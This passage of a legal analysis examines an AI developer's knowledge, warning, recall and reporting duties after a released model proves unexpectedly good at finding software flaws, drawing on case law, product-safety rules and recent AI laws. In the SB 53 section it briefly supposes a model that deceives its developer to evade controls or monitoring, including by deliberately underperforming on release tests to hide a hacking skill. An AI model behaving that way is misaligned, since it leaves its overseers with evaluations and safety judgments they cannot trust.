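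O'Toole, a defense lawyer, argued soon after the decision that the requirement of deliberate action was new in most courts and that prosecutors without evidence of specific efforts should not invoke the doctrine. He pointed out that managers' negligence is often the innocent explanation for a business's ignorance. He had a professional interest in a narrow reading, but he acknowledged that the Court had said little about what would count as deliberate action beyond the facts of the case, and he expected that it would need to say more.

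The more persuasive view is that a failure to test is willful blindness only if it results from a deliberate act, such as telling staff not to test or cancelling a test. A busy team that never gets around to repeating an experiment is negligent, or reckless if the reported danger is serious enough. An executive who believes the report and forbids staff to check it has acted deliberately, and so has one who orders a check with a tool setup or token limit that is expected to make it fail. Ordering such a check most closely resembles Pentalpha's conduct, because it produces a reassuring document from someone who lacked what they needed to find the problem.

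Motive could also matter. Some appeals courts require proof that the defendant avoided knowledge in order to escape prosecution, which may be hard to show if a developer had ordinary commercial reasons for not testing. A claimant who can't prove deliberate avoidance can still argue recklessness where the law accepts it.

### Whose knowledge belongs to the company

Courts attribute to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs, even if those employees are not senior. The Bank of New England case largely concerned the staff of one branch, where a customer named James McDonough made 31 withdrawals of more than $10,000 in cash by presenting two to four smaller checks at once. The bank reported none of them at the time. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer".

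The trial judge also told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee understood one part of the reporting rule and another understood a different part, the bank understood both. Bownes upheld this instruction. He reasoned that large companies divide up their work and information, and should not escape liability just because nobody combined what the employees knew. The two head tellers who stood trial were acquitted, but the bank's conviction stood.

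The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way under the False Claims Act. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had promised impartial advice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the government accused it of concealing work for companies with an interest in the same subject. The trial judge had told the jury to combine the knowledge of all SAIC's employees into one "collective pool".

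The appeals court vacated the False Claims Act verdict but left a breach of contract finding in place. The instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if no single employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. In the court's view, this amounted to liability for negligence or honest mistake.

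The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit observed that the government in the bank case still had to show that specific employees had wrongful intent. It also thought that the False Claims Act already dealt with companies that keep information in separate compartments. If a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth, a claimant could use that to show deliberate ignorance or recklessness. But the claimant couldn't prove knowledge just by adding together facts that different people innocently knew.

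An AI developer could face this problem when an evaluator knows that a new harness makes the model much better at finding exploitable flaws, and a sales employee knows that a suspicious customer has built such a harness. Under the bank court's approach, the company knows both facts, but under the D.C. Circuit's, it may not count as knowing them together unless it deliberately or recklessly failed to connect them. Developers have a legitimate reason to limit who sees dangerous results, since a leak could help attackers. They are in a much better position if those limits include a reliable way to get the results to someone with the authority to act.

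Federal consumer product law avoids much of this dispute by defining when a firm knows. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule on imputed knowledge, 16 CFR 1115.11, a firm has obtained information once an employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance receives it. The Commission also treats the firm as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care, including what a reasonably fast investigation would have found.

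A companion rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1115.14*, ordinarily allows at most five days for information to reach the chief executive or the official responsible for reporting. An investigation should take no more than ten days unless the firm can justify a longer one. Both limits exclude weekends and holidays. After that, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats the firm as having considered everything a diligent investigation would have found. These rules determine when a firm must report a hazard in a consumer product. They apply to AI models only by analogy, but they help show how quickly a regulator expects a company to find out whether a warning is true.

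### What different kinds of evidence support

The weakest evidence of a capability is a single anecdote, such as a customer's post claiming that the model broke into a test server. The post may omit the model version or the tools used, and the customer may have done the difficult part. On its own, it gives the company little more than a reason to investigate. It counts for more if several unconnected customers describe the same thing, or if an employee could have checked the claim in an afternoon.

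An outside report that nobody has repeated can be much stronger evidence if it includes full transcripts, the exact model version and the number of failed attempts, because the developer can then judge the result before repeating it. Such a report makes the developer aware of a specific risk, which is one element of recklessness. Whether it is reckless to continue without changes then depends on how serious the danger would be and how easily the developer could reduce it while checking. The report is rarely enough to establish actual knowledge of the capability, because results vary so much between harnesses.

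A company usually counts as knowing about a capability once the result has been reproduced. If its own staff reproduce the result on the version that customers use, the company can no longer attribute it to a different server, an old version or unacknowledged human help. It can still dispute how much the capability matters, since a model may, for example, find flaws that existing free software finds just as well.

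That second argument is also difficult to make when an internal evaluation crosses a threshold in the company's own safety framework. The company chose the threshold in advance as the point where it would need stronger safeguards or have to stop, so a plaintiff can use the framework to show that the company understood both the result and its importance. The company could answer that it had set the threshold cautiously, or that the framework's wording left the decision to its judgment. SaferAI found such wording to be common in these frameworks.

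Confirmed harmful use is the strongest evidence that the danger is real, but not always the best evidence of the model's capability, because a skilled criminal might have succeeded without the model. If investigators establish that the model was essential to the harm, the company has notice of both the harm and the capability, and will struggle to argue that the next similar incident was unforeseeable.

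A company's response to evidence can also reveal what it thought earlier. The Bank of New England learned in August 1984 that law enforcement was investigating McDonough, but filed no reports on his withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. Bownes allowed the jury to consider that delay when deciding what the bank had intended before August.

### The hypothetical case on days 1, 10 and 30

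In the hypothetical case, the tester's report about the model's skill at finding software flaws reaches the safety team on day 1. On day 10 the developer's engineers reproduce the result on the current version, and on day 30 they brief senior management. Throughout, customers keep using the hosted model and the weights remain available for download.

On day 1, the company has actual knowledge that it has received a report, since a member of the safety team can understand what it means. At most, someone could argue that the company has constructive knowledge of the capability itself, but the argument is weak because due care means checking the report, and no reasonable check would have finished that day. Continuing to distribute the model for a few hours is unlikely to be reckless unless the report is both detailed and alarming. Willful blindness would require more, such as an employee believing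 the report and deleting it so that nobody follows it up.

By day 10, the strongest state of mind one could argue for is actual knowledge of the capability. The engineers learned of it in the course of their work, and under the ordinary rule their knowledge counts as the company's even though management has heard nothing. Recklessness about the resulting danger is also arguable if the flaws are serious and nobody has considered temporary restrictions. A claim that the company knowingly deceived its customers would be harder to make. If the engineers don't know that the sales team is still advertising the old test results, the claim depends on combining what the two groups know, and the D.C. Circuit's decision would be a serious obstacle to that under a law like the False Claims Act.

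If a manager who believed the report had stopped the engineers from repeating the test, there would be no reproduced result, and the best argument that the company knew on day 10 would be willful blindness. If the engineers had tried and failed to reproduce the result, an honest belief that the tester was wrong would be a good answer to that argument. That answer would be less convincing if the engineers had used a different harness from the tester's.

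On day 30, the most that can be argued is that the people who can stop distribution have actual knowledge of both the capability and the danger. Management can now compare the result with the company's public statements, so a claimant no longer needs to combine what different employees knew. If a civil statute imposes a duty to act and treats reckless violations as willful, a decision to continue without safeguards could count as a willful violation. A criminal statute that requires willfulness would usually also require proof that management knew it was breaking the law. The engineers' briefing does not provide that proof, but a memo from the company's lawyers might.

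The briefing would matter less under the consumer product rules. Even if the company took the full five working days to pass the report upward and then another ten to investigate, its time would run out around day 22. By day 30 the Commission would treat the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, whether or not anyone had told management.

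## Duties to warn, report and recall in product law

Once a company learns that a product it has sold is dangerous, American product law may require it to warn people, report to a regulator or recall the product. Courts created the duty to warn and apply it to products in general. Congress created the reporting duties, which cover particular goods such as household products and cars. A duty to recall nearly always depends on a government order. Nobody wrote these rules with AI models in mind, so applying them to one usually means arguing by analogy.

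### Warning people after a sale

The standard statement of the duty to warn is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow it, but many do. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A claimant has to prove four things:

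1. There is a substantial risk that the product will harm people or property, and the seller is aware of this or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people who might need a warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty to warn can apply to a product that was not defective when sold. A developer could therefore owe a warning about an unexpected capability even if its release testing was faultless.

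*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, decided by the federal district court in New Hampshire in 2012, shows how a judge applies the factors. In 2006 Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a speedway. Textron had made the car and sold it to a dealer, which leased it to the speedway for a race weekend. The only warning about riding on the back was on the dashboard, where someone standing at the rear wouldn't see it. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of a man who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. A Textron in-house lawyer asked for more details but apparently told nobody else at the company.

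Textron argued that Jenks and the speedway already knew the danger. Judge Joseph DiClerico answered that section 10 concerns what a reasonable seller would assume about users, regardless of what a particular victim knew. There was also evidence that Textron could easily have traced the car, because the dealer used to ask Textron for replacement decals. DiClerico allowed the claimants to present the claim at trial. He noted that a judge must first check that the evidence supports all four factors, since warning people after a sale is "typically a substantial post-sale undertaking".

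New Hampshire's highest court had not ruled on the duty, so DiClerico predicted how it would rule. He cited decisions under the laws of about a dozen other states, including New York, Massachusetts and Iowa. Most courts that have considered the duty accept some version of it, but a defense-side writer on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, under the pen name Bexis, cites decisions rejecting it in Illinois, Mississippi and Oklahoma.

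Section 10 leaves open how hard a seller must look for problems. The defense lawyer Kenneth Ross writes in *Post-Sale Duties*, Medmarc's guide for medical device makers, that sellers don't have to monitor their products constantly but can't ignore problems. A later warning also doesn't excuse the sale of a product that was already defective, so a developer could warn every customer promptly and still be liable for what it originally released.

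### Why courts rarely require a recall

Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller has voluntarily undertaken one. In both cases, the claimant must also show that the seller failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. According to the official comment, manufacturers improve many products over time and would face incalculable costs if every improvement obliged them to recall older units. The comment adds that government agencies are better than courts at gathering information about a recall's effects.

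In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Manufacturing Co.* (1993), a case about a farm cultivator, the Kansas Supreme Court recognized a duty to warn buyers whom the manufacturer can readily trace if a defect that was unforeseeable at the time of sale turns out to threaten life. The court refused to add a duty to recall or refit the machines, reasoning in a passage quoted by Bexis that agencies and legislatures can better weigh the cost of finding and altering products already in use. The Kansas duty to warn is narrower than the one in section 10 because it covers only life-threatening defects. Skill at finding software flaws mainly endangers data and money, so a Kansas court might not require a warning about it.

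Bexis lists decisions against a general duty to recall under the laws of more than 30 states, involving products from forklifts to cigarette lighters. Many come from federal judges predicting state law, and Bexis is arguing for one side, but there is little contrary authority, so the law on this point is close to settled.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to notify the public of a substantial hazard and to repair, replace or refund the product. In November 2026, CPSC announced that a federal court in Maryland had dismissed Amazon's challenge to orders covering more than 400,000 hazardous products. Amazon had disputed whether the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to it when it handles goods for other sellers. Companies that host other developers' models could face a similar dispute.

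The exception for voluntary recalls could apply to an AI developer that announces the removal of a dangerous capability but leaves an older version running under another name. If product law treats the withdrawal as a recall, the developer could be liable for carrying it out carelessly, even though it had no duty to withdraw anything. A cautious lawyer therefore has some reason to advise against a public announcement. But the risk is easy to exaggerate, because the developer only has to act reasonably, and Ross thinks juries don't expect a recall to reach every unit.

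### Recalling old units and supplying new ones

Section 11 covers products the seller has already sold. A manufacturer that discovers weak rungs in its ladders may have no duty to retrieve the ones in people's garages. But every ladder it ships afterwards is a new sale, and a court can judge that sale by what the manufacturer knew or should have known at the time.

Bexis argues that the law doesn't require companies to take legal products off the market. In the leading example, *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a company was not liable for failing to withdraw children's aspirin. The Food and Drug Administration had already examined evidence linking aspirin to a serious illness, asked for more studies and decided that warnings were enough in the meantime, and the court gave that decision serious weight. An AI developer that has just discovered a capability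 has no comparable regulatory decision to rely on. *Lance v. Wyeth*, a later Pennsylvania case, allowed a claim that a company had negligently sold a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Even where a company is free to keep selling a product, it may have to compensate people injured by later sales.

The distinction between old units and new ones matters most for hosted models. The customer never takes possession of the model. The developer runs it on its own servers each time the customer sends a prompt, which looks more like supplying something new than like leaving an old product alone. In this respect, the developer resembles a car rental company more than a car dealer. A rental company that learns a car has bad brakes and rents it out again is at fault for the new rental, regardless of the law on recalls. Many states already hold commercial lessors to the same strict liability as sellers,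 and DiClerico had predicted earlier in the *Jenks* case that New Hampshire would too.

The reasons for limiting recalls also apply less strongly, because the developer doesn't have to find customers or collect anything from them, and it can often restrict a capability for everyone within hours. One reason still applies, which is that a court may be badly placed to weigh the consequences of cutting off a capability for every customer, including security teams that use it to protect their own systems.

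A developer could also argue that the only sale took place when the customer signed the contract, and that answering prompts is just performance of that contract. This is unconvincing if the contract allows the developer to change or suspend the model whenever it likes. A better defense would be that a hosted model is a service, and that product liability law doesn't apply to services. But negligence law would still require the developer to take reasonable care for as long as it provides the service.

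The argument that a hosted model is supplied afresh with each use is therefore fairly strong, though it is still an analogy. The lack of a recall duty should protect a developer when people have already downloaded copies of its weights. It gives much less protection to a developer that leaves the download page up or keeps running the hosted version unchanged.

### Whether an AI model is a product

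The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, but services do not. Software has never fitted neatly into this definition, and an AI model that customers use over the internet fits even less well.

The best-known American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a May 2025 order by Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to its characters, died by suicide. The company asked Conway to dismiss the product liability claims, arguing that the app was a service and that the claims concerned ideas and expression. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims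 arose from defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but she did not extend this to ideas or expression within the app.

Conway decided in the order that product liability law could apply to the app, but she did so before trial, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. She did not find the app defective or hold that every language model is a product. She did allow a claim against Google as the alleged manufacturer of a component, which comes closer to treating the underlying technology as a product. Some commentators have described the order as a ruling that AI is a product, and others as only a refusal to end the case early, but its wording supports a position between these. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the order.

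Conway's distinction is hard to apply to a dangerous capability. If a model writes a program that breaks into a server, the victim's complaint could be about what the model wrote or about a design that let anyone obtain it. The second is closer to the complaint about age checks in *Garcia*. A working attack program also has less in common with ideas and expression than a conversation does, because the harm comes from running it rather than reading it.

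### The four factors in the hypothetical case

In the hypothetical case, the tester's report arrives on day 1 and the developer's engineers reproduce the result on day 10. If a court treats the model as a product, the section 10 factors apply differently to the two forms the developer supplies.

| Factor | Hosted version | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a substantial risk | Arguable on day 1 and much stronger by day 10 | The same knowledge, with a risk that may be greater because users can remove safeguards |
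| Identifiable people who are unaware | Customers have accounts, and the published test results told them that the rates were low | Most people with copies are unknown, but the developer can identify some hosting companies |
| A warning that people can receive and act on | An email can tell customers to limit what the model can reach and to watch for misuse | A public notice reaches people who happen to look, and hosting companies can add filters |
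| A risk that justifies the burden | Sending the warning is cheap, and the developer can restrict the model before attackers learn of the capability | Posting the warning is cheap, but attackers who read it may already have an unrestricted copy |

The case for warning users of the hosted version is strong by day 10. Ross notes that some courts have gone further and required companies to tell past customers about safety improvements. Those courts relied on a continuing relationship with the buyer, a limited market and the negligible cost of giving notice. A developer that bills its customers every month has a continuing relationship with them and can notify them at little cost, even if its market is large.

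When weights are open, the main obstacle to warning the people who have them is finding them. Ross writes that a duty to warn may never arise if the seller has no records of its customers. This would reward developers for releasing weights without tracking who takes them. A court could reduce the problem by focusing on warnings to hosting companies, which each serve many users and can act on a warning. The developer could warn them without announcing the capability publicly.

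For both versions, however, the people most at risk may be the owners of the software in which the model finds flaws, rather than the model's users. Jenks wasn't Textron's customer either, but a sticker on the back of the golf car could have warned him. The owner of a hacked server never sees the model or any warning printed beside it, and warning the hacker would achieve nothing.

To succeed under section 10, that owner would have to show that a warning to somebody else would have prevented the attack. For example, a warning might have led an honest customer to secure a stolen account, or a software maintainer to fix a particular flaw. But a maintainer can do little if told only that a model has become good at finding flaws. The developer would also argue that the criminal caused the loss. If the loss was purely financial, it may not count as harm to persons or property.

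A claim that the developer should have restricted the model avoids part of this difficulty, because the owner would not need to identify someone who would have read a warning and acted on it. The owner would still have to prove negligence or a defect and overcome the argument about the criminal's responsibility. When a capability mainly endangers outsiders, the developer's choices about what to keep supplying matter more than its warnings to customers.

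### Reporting to a regulator

A confidential report to a regulator can start an official response without alerting attackers. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report certain dangers immediately. The duty begins when a company has information from which it could reasonably conclude, for example, that its product breaches certain safety standards, is defective in a way that could put the public at substantial risk of injury, or exposes people to an unreasonable danger of being killed or badly hurt.

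CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* gives companies 24 hours to report once they have this information. A company that is truly uncertain may first take the ten working days described earlier to investigate. The duty applies even if the product has not hurt anyone.

In its regulation on reporting, CPSC warns companies not to wait until they are certain. It lists independent laboratory results, engineering data, complaints and lawsuits among the evidence they should study. A company can report while denying that its product is defective, and many reports lead to no corrective action. The agency generally can't publish what a company reports unless the company agrees or the agency takes a formal step such as filing a complaint.

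Section 15(b) covers consumer products, so it would apply to a talking toy with a dangerous fault but probably not to a model that businesses use through an interface. If it did apply to the hypothetical case, the tester's report would justify a short investigation. Once its engineers had reproduced the result on day 10, the company would find it hard to claim much uncertainty about what the model could do, but it could still argue that the capability wasn't a defect.

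The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses a knife to explain that a dangerous product is not always defective. A knife can injure someone because it is sharp, but it has to be sharp to be useful, and its usefulness outweighs the risk. By contrast, a kite may be more beautiful when made of material that conducts electricity, but it has a design defect because it could touch a power line and electrocute someone. The agency also considers how obvious the risk is, who is exposed to it, and whether the company could have foreseen misuse.

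A developer would compare its model to the knife in CPSC's examples, because defenders need the same skill at finding flaws that attackers want. But a newly discovered capability is more like the kite in one important respect. Everyone can see that a knife is sharp, while customers who have read the developer's reassuring test results have no reason to expect the danger. Warning customers would weaken the comparison with the kite, but it wouldn't make the capability any safer for outsiders. CPSC limits its definition of a defect to its own statute, so its examples would be persuasive but not binding in a case about AI.

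### Gree and Royal Sovereign

Companies that report late usually face civil penalties. In August 2026, for instance, Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to immediately report a treadmill's fall hazard, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Criminal cases are rare, and the two best-known ones involved conduct much worse than ordinary delay.

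Simon Chu and Charley Loh were part-owners of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) describes what the two men knew. By July 2012, Loh knew that some of the dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire, and had said that the company should recall them. Over the following weeks, the two men discussed reporting to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and their possible criminal liability if they didn't. At a September meeting with Gree's Chinese representatives, they confirmed the defects and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months.

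During those months an outside laboratory confirmed the hazard, and the men's own lawyer told them they had to report it. They continued to sell the dehumidifiers, with certificates falsely stating that the units met a safety standard. The government counted 285,596 units sold to American retailers in the first four months of 2013 alone, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). Prosecutors said that when Chu and Loh finally reported in March and April 2013, they gave CPSC false and misleading information.

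A jury convicted both men in November 2023 of conspiracy and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Prosecutors had asked for up to ten years. Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st Ever Product Safety Sentences* (July 2025) reported that both men had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so the convictions may not be final.

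The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* mentions more than 450 fires, but that figure covers a larger group of recalled Gree dehumidifiers, including some that neither executive's company had sold. According to Courthouse News, the court did not hold the two men accountable for damage before they unquestionably knew of the danger or after the first recall in 2013. The case concerned the period in between, when they knew of the danger, did not report it and kept selling the dehumidifiers.

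Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, imported and sold more than 33,000 air conditioners with a faulty motor between 2008 and 2014. In November 2010 it told CPSC that it had stopped selling them and knew of only two fires. Prosecutors alleged that it knew of at least 16 and was still selling the air conditioners. A woman died in 2016 after her air conditioner caught fire, and the company didn't recall the models until 2021.

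The company pleaded guilty in August 2025 to willfully failing to report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*, a court sentenced it in April 2026 to pay an $8 million fine and $395,786 in restitution. It had already agreed to the maximum civil penalty of $16.025 million, and it has stopped selling consumer products. Morrison Foerster (2025) described the case as only the second criminal resolution reached by a company under the Act.

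Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) argues that the false statement about the number of fires enabled prosecutors to bring criminal charges. The offense was failing to report, which doesn't require a lie. But Gree and Royal Sovereign both misled the agency as well as delaying, and a misleading answer makes it much easier to prove that a failure to report was deliberate. Neither case suggests that a developer would risk prosecution by taking two weeks to check a tester's result. If a statute required it to report, a developer that had confirmed the result, planned a delay and given a regulator old figures would look much more like those two companies.

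### Cars and the ignition switch

Car manufacturers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. Since the deadline runs from the manufacturer's own decision, a company might be tempted to keep investigating and never decide. Federal courts have held that a manufacturer can't avoid its duties that way and must act if it should have recognized the defect.

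General Motors (GM) took well over a year to report a dangerous defect in its ignition switches. The switch in some of its cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that some of its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could prevent airbags from inflating. The company didn't tell the regulator until February 2014. GM paid $900 million under the agreement, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

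Part of the confusion began in 2006, when a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators later struggled to understand why older cars had the problem and newer ones didn't. An AI developer that changes a model without changing its name can create the same difficulty for its own staff and outside testers.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by legislation some of the questions that American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to update their national laws to comply. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it over a network, and the developer of an AI system counts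 as its manufacturer. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer knew of the defect or was careless.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses that defense, and so can be liable for a defect that arose after release, if the cause is within its control and is either software or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates is enough to give it control.

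Manufacturers also have a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded it. For a product still under the manufacturer's control, knowledge that becomes available after release also counts. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its hosted model in week ten therefore can't rely only on what anyone could have known in week one. A model already on the market before the new rules began can also come under them if the developer later modifies it substantially, including through an update.

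Open weights may fall outside the directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer group that publishes a model for research has a good claim to the exemption, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers to a paid service has a weaker one. A license that restricts how people use the weights could rule out the exemption. A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in the model, but the original developer is not.

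Even if the exemption doesn't apply, a developer of open weights doesn't have to retrieve every copy. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that supplies an update isn't responsible for a user's failure to install it. This would help a developer that publishes a safer version of its weights defend against a claim that it should have provided an update, but it might not help if the original weights were defective when released.

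The directive also limits claims to individuals, who can be compensated for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. In the hypothetical case, if an attacker broke into a business's servers, the business would have to rely on other law. Someone whose family photographs the attacker destroyed could claim, but would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

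## What AI laws require once a model is on the market

Product law mostly applies to AI developers by analogy, but several recent laws regulate them explicitly. The most important are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Each requires developers to report certain incidents to a public body, but learning that a released model is more capable than expected usually doesn't count as an incident. The discovery can still trigger other duties, such as reassessing the model, following a published safety framework or correcting a public claim.

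| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| What a developer must report | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
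| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

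### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to CalMatters (2025).

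SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The tester's finding in the hypothetical case fits none of them.

| Critical safety incident | The hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this "results in death or bodily injury" | The developer published the weights itself, and nobody has reported an injury |
| "Harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk | Nobody has reported an attack |
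| Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | The model did what the tester asked |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Nothing suggests that the model deceived anyone |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directed the model step by step in a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attack fell outside the definition.

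Deception of the developer is the only category that doesn't require harm, and it could cover some unexpected capabilities. Suppose a model hid its hacking skill by deliberately performing badly on the release tests. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but these tests were designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. If it doesn't, and the hidden skill increased catastrophic risk enough, the developer would plausibly have a duty to report within 15 days.

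According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty clause applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

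Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes. The tester could use it, but the state would have an incident to investigate only if the finding met one of the four definitions.

SB 53 is more useful against a developer that ignores its own safety framework, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A framework might promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold for hacking skill. If the developer's engineers confirm on day 10 that the model has crossed it, failing to add those safeguards can violate the law even if nobody has been hurt. California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million.

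The extent of this duty depends on what the company chose to promise. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan. If the wording is vague, as SaferAI found in many frameworks, the Attorney General would have little to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework after an unwelcome discovery, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

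In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Both complaints are allegations, and a court would have to decide what the framework required.

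SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. On day 1, a statement that testing had found little risk would probably qualify for that exception. It would be hard to defend as reasonable if managers repeated it after the briefing on day 30. The prohibition wouldn't help a claimant whose complaint was about ordinary fraud or theft, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and its management.

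### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have come closer to covering a discovery. It would have required companies to report a safety incident that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm. The incident still had to be of a listed type, such as a model acting without a user's request or someone stealing its weights, so a good test result alone might not have been enough.

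Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it on California's law. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws as having "substantially identical text". If that includes the definition of an incident, the hypothetical developer has nothing to report in New York either.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. Governor Hochul's office announced a higher penalty for repeat violations and a requirement to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The shorter deadline matters most to companies with slow internal procedures. A developer that needs ten days to confirm an incident might comply with both laws, but one that confirms it on day 2 and spends another week preparing its report would meet California's deadline and miss New York's.

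### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer, so the rules could apply to both versions in the hypothetical case.

Under Article 55, the developer must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. These thresholds are much lower than California's, and a single death could be enough. But something harmful must already have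 happened, so the tester's report alone doesn't meet the definition.

The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
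| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer that signed the Code must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. Delaney and colleagues note that other developers don't have to follow the Code but must still show that they comply with the Act.

Unlike the American laws, the EU rules also require a developer to respond to a discovery before any harm occurs. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the use of their models. Signatories to the Code explain in a Model Report why they consider a model safe enough. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, such as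 through new tools or more computing power, and developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations.

The hypothetical result fits those examples well. On day 1, the developer could reasonably check the tester's work first. Once its engineers reproduce the result on day 10, it has strong reason to doubt the old assessment. The developer would have to revise the Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update. If the revised assessment found the risk unacceptable, the developer would also have to reduce it.

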